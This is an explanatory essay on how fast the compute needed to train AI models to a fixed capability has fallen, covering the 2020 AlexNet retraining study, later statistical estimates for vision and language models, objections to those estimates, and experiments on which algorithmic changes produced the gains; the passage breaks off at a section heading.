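# What decades of exponential gains in AI algorithmic efficiency would mean for AI forecasts

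## The question asked in 2020 and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. It improves as researchers find better network designs, training methods and data. Efficiency has risen steeply since 2012, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) took off. These gains come on top of those from more and better hardware, since a better algorithm needs less computation even on the same machine.

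Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, had halved about every 16 months, a 44-fold drop by 2019. In their conclusion they asked what "decades of exponential improvement in the algorithmic efficiency of AI" might lead to, and answered, "We're not sure." They added that their results had led them to ask the question, and that this made them think a future with powerful AI services and technology was modestly more likely.

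They had Moore's Law in mind, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. It dates from 1965, when a chip held 64 transistors, the equivalent of six doublings. Anyone who naively extended that trend would have predicted personal computers and smartphones. A 44-fold gain is about five and a half doublings, so the AI trend in 2020 rested on about as little evidence as Moore's Law did in 1965. The comparison slightly favors the AI trend, because people remember Moore's Law for having held.

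Hernandez and Brown wrote that if the field began to see only incremental gains, say 2x every 5 years, that would be a widely understandable sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. They did not predict whether progress would slow or continue. In a footnote to OpenAI's post announcing the results, they explained that credible forecasts on such topics are a substantial undertaking, which they would rather avoid than do badly. Their measurement led to a modest update, but they wrote that the update to long-term expectations about AI could be large if efficiency on the capabilities people care about kept improving at a similar rate.

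Nor did they define "powerful AI services". A workable reading is AI systems, offered for use, that can do most economically valuable cognitive work.

### Counting computation

An AI model uses computation at two stages. Training sets the model's internal numbers by exposing it to data, and the developer pays for it once. Inference runs the trained model to produce output, and its cost grows with every use. OpenAI notes that inference makes up most of the total computing cost of a successful product. The 16-month halving time applies to training, and it is easy to confuse with the falling price of inference. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses the 2020 rate as one of its inputs. It also cites a 280-fold fall, over two years, in the cost of running a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a broad exam-style test, but says the two quantities are not directly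 comparable.

The unit for both stages is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. The base version of the Transformer, the 2017 network design that today's language models are based on, took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, by Hernandez and Brown's figures. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

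Counting operations instead of dollars keeps chip prices out of the measure. Hernandez and Brown found a 10-fold fall in the FLOP needed to reach one accuracy target on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Entrants in a public contest had cut the dollar cost of reaching the same target 184-fold, but that figure also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware.

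Measuring progress in algorithms requires holding capability fixed. For a classic problem such as sorting a list, difficulty is just the length of the list, and a computer scientist can write down how the number of steps grows with it. Machine learning has no such measure of difficulty, and test scores are a poor substitute. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. They instead pick one level of performance and count the FLOP each new method needs to reach it. The result usually includes the benefit of better training data as well as better algorithms, so "algorithmic" is a slightly loose word for it.

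The same idea works for a single improvement, and there it goes by the name of compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give the recipe:

1. Train a model by the old method with an amount of compute C, and record its performance.
2. Apply the improvement at the same C, and record the higher performance.
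3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would have needed five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. This number is specific to a task and a family of models. Teaching a model to use a calculator may produce a large gain on arithmetic and none on translation, whereas extra training compute tends to help on all kinds of tasks. The gain can also change with the amount of compute used, which is a central point of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

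A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference year, has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation, except that a FLOP achieves more each year, while a dollar buys less.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) derives effective compute from the formula for training compute, which is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) times the amount of training data. The paper treats better algorithms as equivalent to having more parameters and more data. Effective compute is proportional to the product of effective parameters and effective data, so their growth rates add. If each doubled every 16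 months, effective compute would double every 8.

Better hardware and more spending also multiply effective compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how hardware determines the number of operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine the performance those operations produce. If a dollar buys twice as many operations as before, the algorithm needs a third as many for the same performance, and the developer spends five times as much, effective compute rises by 2 × 3 × 5, or 30-fold.

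Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make this calculation with current estimates in *From AGI to ASI*. They have effective compute growing 1.5x a year from better hardware, 2.5x from growing investment and 3x from better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10x a year. Ten more years at that rate would raise effective compute by a factor of 10¹⁰. This is close to the 2020 question, but with all three factors combined. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound.

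### What a rate amounts to over decades

Researchers state the speed of progress either as a halving time or as a factor per year. A halving time of h months corresponds to an annual factor of 2^(12/h), so sixteen months gives 2^0.75, or 1.68x a year, and eight months gives 2^1.5, or 2.83x. The halving time in months is 12 × log 2 / log(annual factor), so 10x a year means halving every 3.6 months.

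Four rates cover most of what people have proposed. The slowest is the slowdown marker of 2x every 5 years, followed by the 16-month halving time from 2020. The third, 3x a year, is rounded from the halving time of about 8 months that Ho and colleagues found for language models from 2012 to 2023. The fourth, 10x a year, is the best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reaches a median of about 10x by comparing individual models directly, but describes that method as quite unreliable. This 10x covers efficiency alone, while the 10x from Genewein and colleagues also includes hardware and spending.

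| Rate of efficiency gain | Annual factor | Total after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x every 5 years | 1.15 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 2x every 16 months | 1.68 | about 180 | about 33,000 | about 5.9 million |
| 3x a year | 3 | about 59,000 | about 3.5 billion | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10x a year | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10³⁰ |

Over thirty years, efficiency would grow 64-fold at the slowdown marker's rate and nearly six-million-fold at the 2020 rate. Ten years at 3x a year would yield a larger gain than twenty years at the 2020 rate. Duration matters as much as speed, so a forecaster who has the rate right but the stopping date wrong can still miss by orders of magnitude.

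Nobody knows the rate nearly precisely enough. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months for their halving time. Over ten years, a 5-month halving time compounds to a gain of about 17 million times, and a 14-month halving time to about 380 times. Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from 2x to 50x a year, which compounds over a decade to between about a thousand and about 10¹⁷. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds that existing estimates of the rate disagree by an order of magnitude.

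The figure in the bottom right-hand cell cannot apply to any actual capability. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take a ten-thousandth of one operation after a 10³⁰-fold gain. Either a rate like 10x a year ends well before then, or it describes a changing set of capabilities, each of them new when the compute needed to train it starts to fall.

### From the trend to a forecast

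To get from the measured trend to a claim about powerful AI takes four premises.

1. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls exponentially.
2. The same progress brings new capabilities nearer, including ones that no model yet has.
3. The fall continues for decades.
4. Powerful AI needs a finite amount of effective compute, and that amount is within reach.

If all four hold, powerful AI arrives sooner than hardware and spending alone would bring it, and then becomes cheap.

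How much sooner algorithmic progress would bring powerful AI depends on its rate. Suppose, for illustration, that powerful AI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run. If hardware and investment grow as Genewein and colleagues assume, they alone would provide that increase in about ten and a half years. If algorithms also add 3x a year, it would take less than six years. If they add only 2x every 5 years, it would take about nine and a half, only about a year sooner than with no algorithmic progress.

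The first premise has the most direct evidence behind it, but it implies little on its own. It would be true even if the previous year's systems took less compute to reproduce every year while the best systems never improved. The second premise connects savings on old results to progress towards new ones. Effective compute already depends on this premise, because it applies efficiency gains measured on things models could already do to developers working at the frontier. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that it was unclear how far their trend would carry over to other tasks, including certain kinds of reasoning. They also described their estimate that effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018 as more speculative than the rest of the paper.

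There is no measurement of the fourth premise. Forecasters can guess how much effective compute powerful AI would take, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers still cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. If some necessary ability does not come from more effective compute of the present kind, the conclusion about arrival fails even if the first three premises are true.

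The claim that powerful AI would then become cheap is in one respect easier to support. Once such a system exists, by whatever route, it is a fixed capability like any other, and the first and third premises are enough to imply that its training cost would fall. For services to be cheap, inference must also get cheaper.

The remaining premise is the third, which Hernandez and Brown declined to judge. According to the same safety report, experts disagree about whether efficiency can keep growing at its recent pace, especially beyond 2030. The record for deep learning starts in 2012, so it covers about 15 years, and spending on AI was also rising fast for most of that time. Projecting the same rate for another two or three decades would mean extrapolating over a longer period than the record covers.

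## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen

Hernandez and Brown tested the first premise by training old and new image classifiers and counting the operations each one needed. Most later researchers have worked from published figures on models that other people trained, which costs far less but relies more on statistical judgment.

### The AlexNet experiment

Hernandez and Brown set their target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the score of the version of AlexNet they used. Top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the correct label is among an image classifier's five highest-ranked guesses.

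They then trained later networks from scratch until each one matched AlexNet. For most of them, they used the example code and suggested settings from PyTorch, an open-source library, and did very little tuning. The compute for each network is the FLOP per training image, multiplied by the number of images in an epoch (one full pass through the 1.28 million training images) and the number of epochs the network needs to match AlexNet.

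The number of images per epoch is the same for every network, so training compute can be compared by multiplying epochs by operations per image. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, which gives 69.3 billion. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network whose developers supplied its training figures, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, which gives 1.56 billion. Dividing the first result by the second gives the 44-fold gain. Six networks have held the record for least compute.

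| Network | Year | Epochs to reach the target | Billion operations per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needs more operations per image than AlexNet but only about an eleventh as many epochs. ShuffleNet's savings come more from using fewer operations per image than from needing fewer epochs.

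Ten other networks in the comparison never held the record. VGG-11, from 2014, took about 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's level, although its final accuracy was higher. ResNet-50 reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 2.2. So the 44-fold gain applies to the method that needed the least compute at each date, and a typical new network improved on AlexNet by much less.

The result also depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the last 28 added only 0.3 points. If training had stopped at 62 epochs, the measured gain would have been 30-fold, which is a third less, but the halving time would have been only about two months longer.

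The learning rate, which sets how far training adjusts the network at each step, made a bigger difference. At first, many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the training schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Hernandez and Brown replaced these sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by 2x to 4x, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. Dividing the 44-fold gain by 4 would leave 11-fold over seven years, the figure they give for Moore's Law over the same period. Exempting AlexNet is probably less unfair than it looks, because its compute is counted to the end of training, where the schedule matters little.

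Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold estimate was more likely to be too low than too high. The designers of later networks tuned them for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, and the AlexNet code in the experiment probably starts training from better initial values than the original did. The estimate also excludes savings from lower-precision arithmetic and fuller use of the chips. However, it covers only the final training run, so it also excludes the compute for the automated search through possible network designs that partly produced EfficientNet.

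Six points are also too few to show that the fall was exponential, which would mean a steady halving time. Going by the years in the table, the halving time was about 11 months from AlexNet to GoogLeNet, about 16 months from GoogLeNet to the first ShuffleNet, and just under two years from that ShuffleNet to EfficientNet. The increase could reflect a slowdown or noise.

### Other tasks

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate might depend heavily on the accuracy level they had picked, so they made a quicker check at ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%. The compute needed to reach that level fell 10-fold in four years, a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised at how close this was to the 16 months for AlexNet's level.

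Machine translation improved much faster. The Transformer matched Seq2Seq, a translation system from three years earlier, about a fifth of the way through training, after about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the gain was 61-fold, or a halving every six months. Compared with GNMT, a system only a year older than the Transformer, the gain was 9-fold, or a halving every four months.

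In the board game Go, AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero about a year later with an eighth of the compute. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its player, OpenAI Five, to the same skill only two months later with a fifth of the compute, so the compute needed halved every 25 days. At that rate, it would fall about 25,000-fold in a year.

Hernandez and Brown warn against reading the Go and Dota figures that way, because they cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of a single research group rather than a whole field. The game's rules also changed about every two weeks during Dota's original ten months of training, and nobody knows how much of the extra compute went into adapting to those changes. Even so, Go would have needed only a further 3x efficiency gain over five years, and Dota a further 5x, to overtake the rate for image classification.

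All of these tasks had attracted heavy investment, and researchers already agreed that progress on them had been large. A sample chosen this way provides little evidence about tasks on which researchers had tried and made no progress. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates of improvement on similar tasks but made no prediction about others.

### Estimating the rate from published models

To estimate the rate without retraining any models, a researcher needs three facts about each published model: its training compute, its performance and its release date. The simplest method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that successively set a record for reaching it with the least compute, and plot their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The slope of a line drawn through these points gives the rate at which the required compute has fallen.

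The estimated rate of progress can depend heavily on which capability level is held fixed. If the level is easy, early models can reach it with a modest amount of extra compute, so better algorithms look unimportant. If it is hard, early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach it, so nearly all the progress appears to come from algorithms. Epoch AI found that, for ImageNet, moving between an easy level and a hard one could change the estimated rate about tenfold. Hernandez and Brown found similar rates at different levels, but they tested only two.

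The alternative is to fit one formula to all the models at once, with performance depending on compute, data and date. Any improvement that growth in compute and data cannot explain counts as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of output growth that input growth does not explain. Fitting a formula removes the need to choose a performance level, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the method needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and assumes a particular mathematical relationship that is unlikely to be exactly true.

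#### Vision models

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu took this approach to ImageNet in 2022, using about a hundred computer vision models. They estimated that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months (95% interval: 4 to 25 months), or 2.5x a year. As Epoch AI notes in its summary, the interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the results are consistent even though the central estimate is much faster.

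#### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024. They collected more than 400 models that researchers had tested on three standard collections of English text, and 231 of these had all the information they needed. Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. They started from a known relationship between loss and the size of a model and its training data:

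L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied N by e^(at) and D by e^(bt) to get effective parameters and effective data, where t is the number of years since a reference date and a and b are also fitted. The compute needed for a given loss then halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

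The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year and a + b is about 0.99. Epoch AI later recalculated the 95% interval on updated data and got 1.5x to 64x a year, much wider than the originally published 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to about 1.8x to 5.3x a year.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models they had left out of the fit. The version they chose explained about 91% of the variation in those models. Versions in which the exponents α and β differ or change over time did almost as well, at 88% to 91%. In those versions, the compute saved by better algorithms can depend on the size of the training run, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the gain is the same at every scale or grows with scale.

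#### Benchmarks joined on one scale

Predicting Wikipedia text is fairly different from what people use language models for, and most tests of more useful skills become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It assigns each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen so that together they predict the scores. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

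The next step relates capability to training compute:

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability and F is its training FLOP. The slope k is how much capability rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Compute and algorithms improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell which raised C. The researchers therefore estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each.

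The average k was 0.168. Excluding models distilled from (trained on the outputs of) a stronger one, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models at each date. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Because k divides an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The rate is 4x a year with the Llama 2 value of 0.20, and 20x with the Llama 3.1 value of 0.12. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the 95% intervals run from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x. The central estimate also rises to about 9x if b comes from the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones.

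#### Lines through the cheapest recent models

The highest estimates have come from drawing lines through the training compute of successive models. One of these, a 2025 estimate by Scher listed in Epoch AI's 2026 essay, has a median fall of 16x a year. Scher used estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten tests. The index is published by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. For each of a series of levels five points apart on the index, Scher drew a line through the models that each reached that level with less compute than any before it.

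At the median slope, the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every three months. A weighted mean, using weights Scher chose by judgment, is about 60x a year, or a halving every two months. Slopes for individual capability levels range from 2x to about 30,000x a year. After also considering other work, Scher settled on 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

Two other results in Epoch AI's essay are lower. A 2025 statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker is 3x a year, with an interval from 2x to 40x. The essay also compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two models took about the same compute to train, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Estimating how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match that score gives a rate of 2x to 5x a year.

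### Objections to the estimates

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, challenges a basic assumption of the statistical fits. Ho and colleagues let the quality of algorithms depend only on the date, which assumes that all labs are equally good at any one time. Some labs have better methods and data than others, and the dataset does not fully record these differences. This can bias the estimates if the quality of a lab's methods influences how much compute it chooses to use, as it may.

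If the labs with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit will count some gains from better methods as gains from compute. That leaves less improvement to be explained by the date, so the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. If labs with poor methods make up for them by using more compute, the estimate will be too high.

Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay and was a lead author of the 2024 study, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He accepts that growth might be as much as nine times slower than the study found, which would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to more than six years.

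Retraining models, as Hernandez and Brown did, reduces the bias by measuring the compute directly, with no need to estimate what extra compute would have achieved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reduces it by using families of models, in which the recipe stays constant while compute varies, so differences between labs cannot distort k. However, its whole estimate then depends on twelve Llama models.

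Researchers can also measure the differences between labs and allow for them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Whitfill is clearly right that labs differ, since some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. Even within one developer, models near the top were typically 41 times as compute-efficient as those near the bottom.

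Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for differences between developers, the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 7.5-fold between the first and last of the three periods they compared. The midpoints of those two periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so the rate is about 3.4x a year. This is close to what Ho and colleagues found, and it counts only progress that developers have in common.

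The agreement is fragile, though. All of the 7.5-fold gain occurred by the middle period. For major developers alone, Mertens and colleagues' coefficients imply a gain of about 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Splitting the same models by training compute gives a gain of about 51-fold for the larger half and 1.7-fold for the smaller half.

In the same data, the least compute that any major developer needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Even if these falls were spread over the whole period from January 2023, when a model first passed that score, to March 2025, they come to about 6x and 60x a year. Estimates from a single dataset can therefore cover most of the range found in the literature, depending on which models the researcher includes and whether they measure the average model or the one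 that needed the least compute.

A trend line is also very sensitive to individual models. A lab with mediocre methods may be the first to reach a capability level because it uses an enormous amount of compute, and the next ordinary model to reach that level will then look like a breakthrough. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, in a year.

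One critic argued that Scher's result came mainly from two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16x a year and the weighted mean fell from just under 60x to 44x. The critic accepted that the claim had been wrong but still thought that slopes so far apart suggested the method was unreliable. They disagreed less about the future than about the method. For one level of performance, the critic forecast that the compute needed would fall about 13-fold over the following year, and Scher forecast 20-fold.

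#### Missing data on post-training

After the main training run, modern models go through post-training, which can include practice on problems with a reward for correct answers. Developers publish very little about how much compute this takes. Epoch AI therefore concludes that none of the estimates fully captures progress in post-training, though it is now central to how the leading labs improve their models. The only published annual rate specifically for post-training is Anthropic's 3x, which the company calls an informal estimate and does not explain.

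The gap can bias the results in either direction. Ho and colleagues deliberately covered only the main training run, so their rate excludes later gains. Another estimate in Epoch AI's list puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, at roughly 10x on some science and mathematics tests. But if a researcher uses scores from after post-training and counts only the compute from before it, new models will appear to need less compute than they do. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, so part of the apparent saving in training compute has moved to inference. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of the main analysis for this reason.

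Developers may also train their models to do well on the benchmarks, in which case the compute needed for a given score would fall faster than the compute needed for real work. Epoch AI thinks this justifies only slightly more skepticism, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

### Comparison with the slowdown marker

Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year takes most of these problems into account and covers all training compute, including post-training. Ho's main argument for rapid progress is that several methods are all consistent with it, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. This is reasonable, but the methods are less independent than they look, because several use Epoch AI's data on training compute and most have to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs over the same few years.

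Newer publications have not settled how fast the compute requirement falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study. Tadepalli (October 2026) largely takes the rate from existing literature and calls for better data on efficiency in the most advanced models.

The slowdown marker is 2x every 5 years, so the table compares the rates over five years. It shows how much each rate would reduce the compute needed, first at the central estimate and then at the slow end of its range.

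| Evidence | Central annual factor | Range | Five-year gain | Five-year gain at the slow end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown marker | 1.15 | | 2 | |
| Retrained image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.68 | none given | 13 | |
| Published vision models | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 | about 100 | 5 |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.5 to 64 | about 140 | 8 |
| Benchmarks joined on one scale | 6 | 1 to 50 | about 7,800 | 1 |
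| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | 100,000 | 32 |
| Scher's overall guess, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 | 3.2 million | 32 |

The ranges for published vision models and for language models are 95% intervals, those in the last two rows are 80% intervals, and the range for joined benchmarks spans the results from three model families.

Every central estimate is well above the slowdown marker. Even with a factor of 4 removed, Hernandez and Brown's result implies a halving every two years, which would give more than a 5-fold gain in five years. Progress would fall below the marker only at the very bottom of the range from the joined benchmarks, or near the worst case of Whitfill's bias, in which the halving time is more than six years. Either is possible, but the retraining experiment and the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b both point to faster progress without relying on a fit across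 different labs.

The compute needed for a fixed capability has very probably been falling much faster than 2x every 5 years. Whether it has fallen at a steady exponential rate is less certain. Ho and colleagues assumed a constant rate in their fits, so the fits are not evidence that the rate is constant. The rise from 1.68x in the oldest estimate to 10x or 20x in the newest doesn't show that progress has sped up, because the tasks, methods and kinds of training also changed. Ho thinks progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, for which there is the least data.

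## What the measured gains are made of

A trend can be extrapolated only if whatever caused it will continue, and it is not obvious what caused the gains in the fastest estimates. In Epoch AI's 2026 essay, Anson Ho compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. The two models have broadly similar designs. DeepSeek-V3 has a different version of attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to relate words to one another, and a different way of tracking word order. It is also a mixture of experts, a model that splits part of its network into many sub-networks and runs only a few of them on each piece of text. At 10x a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient between the two models, and it is hard to see how these changes could account for that.

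Part of the mismatch may come from applying a recent rate to the whole period. But even 3x a year gives a gain of about 700-fold, which is still a lot to get from a few design changes. Ho suggests two other explanations. Much of the gain may come from better training data, and some improvements may save more compute in larger training runs.

### Gains that grow with scale

Suppose a lab plots its models' loss against training compute, both on logarithmic scales. Each training method gives a roughly straight downward line. If a new method halves the compute needed at every size, its line runs parallel to the old one, and a 2x gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP is still 2x at 10²⁵. If the new line is steeper, the two lines move apart as compute grows. The gain might then be 2x for a small model and 100x for a large one, so no single number describes the improvement.

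Most estimates of the rate assume parallel lines, meaning that the compute requirement falls at the same rate at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes this assumption explicitly, because there was too little data to test whether the requirement falls faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain they took from Ho and colleagues' study of language models up to 2023.

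#### Removing components one at a time

Researchers started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain from the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization (rescaling the signal) before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
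| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters in training | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified normalization | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

No single change doubles efficiency, and the gains do not multiply. Bringing back the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule together reduces efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate effects predicts 3.55. For the whole path from the LSTM, the standard language-model design before the Transformer, to a modern Transformer, multiplying the single gains predicts 21.7x, but the measured gain is 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component works worse inside a modern network than it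 did in its original setting, so testing components one at a time exaggerates the gain from each.

The combined figures come from lines fitted across several model sizes, and they depend somewhat on that method. Comparing individual training curves would give 2.7x instead of 1.33x, and 5.9x instead of 7.9x.

Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates for changes they could not test well: about 2x for mixtures of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenizers, which split text into the pieces a model processes. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76x, which is 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

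#### From the LSTM to the Transformer

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. To the results they fitted

L = 1.9 + A/C^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of training can remove. A and α are fitted constants, and α, which sets the slope of the line, is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer.

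Because of that small difference, the LSTM needs almost 100 times as much compute to bring the removable part of the loss down from 3.4 to 2.5, while the Transformer needs only about 27 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows from 7.9x at the easier target to 29x at the harder one. Extending the lines to the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about 77x.

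The smaller improvements show almost no such effect. A Transformer with the four older components has an α of 0.089, so its line is nearly parallel to the modern one. Changing the optimizer also leaves the slope about the same.

Another change that matters more at scale is how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow about equally. Using published formulas and no new training runs, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the older rule carries a compute penalty of 3.7x at 2023 compute levels, and a larger one at higher levels. For many older models, though, nobody knows whether the developers followed the 2020 rule.

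#### Extending the lines to 2023

The compute used for notable models had grown about 4.1x a year and reached roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOP by 2023. At that scale, the estimated gain over an LSTM is the product of three factors:

- 352x from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer scaled by the 2020 rule
- 3.7x from dividing compute between parameters and data by the 2022 rule
- 2.6x from everything else, including the 2x assumed for mixtures of experts

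The total is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to compare their logarithms, so a 100x gain counts twice as much as a 10x gain. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the move to the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes combined might yield only about 20x over the whole period, less than the 32x that Moore's Law would give in ten years.

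A 6.5-fold gap remains between 3,360x and 22,000x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers, a long tail of untested innovations or errors in the slopes could account for it. Some summaries, including Epoch AI's essay and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), give totals above 20,000x. Those figures come from an earlier version of the paper and from larger compute budgets.

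The extrapolation is the weak part of the argument because it extends the lines at least four orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so small errors in slope become large errors in the total. Raising or lowering the difference between the two slopes by 25% gives totals from 485x to 35,860x, even if the lines still match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that constraint, the range is 17x to 2.16 million x. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in these tests.

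Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have done little of that work for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper line, which would shrink the gain. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows over the range they cover, but the 3,360x total is closer to an educated guess.

#### Other evidence for scale dependence

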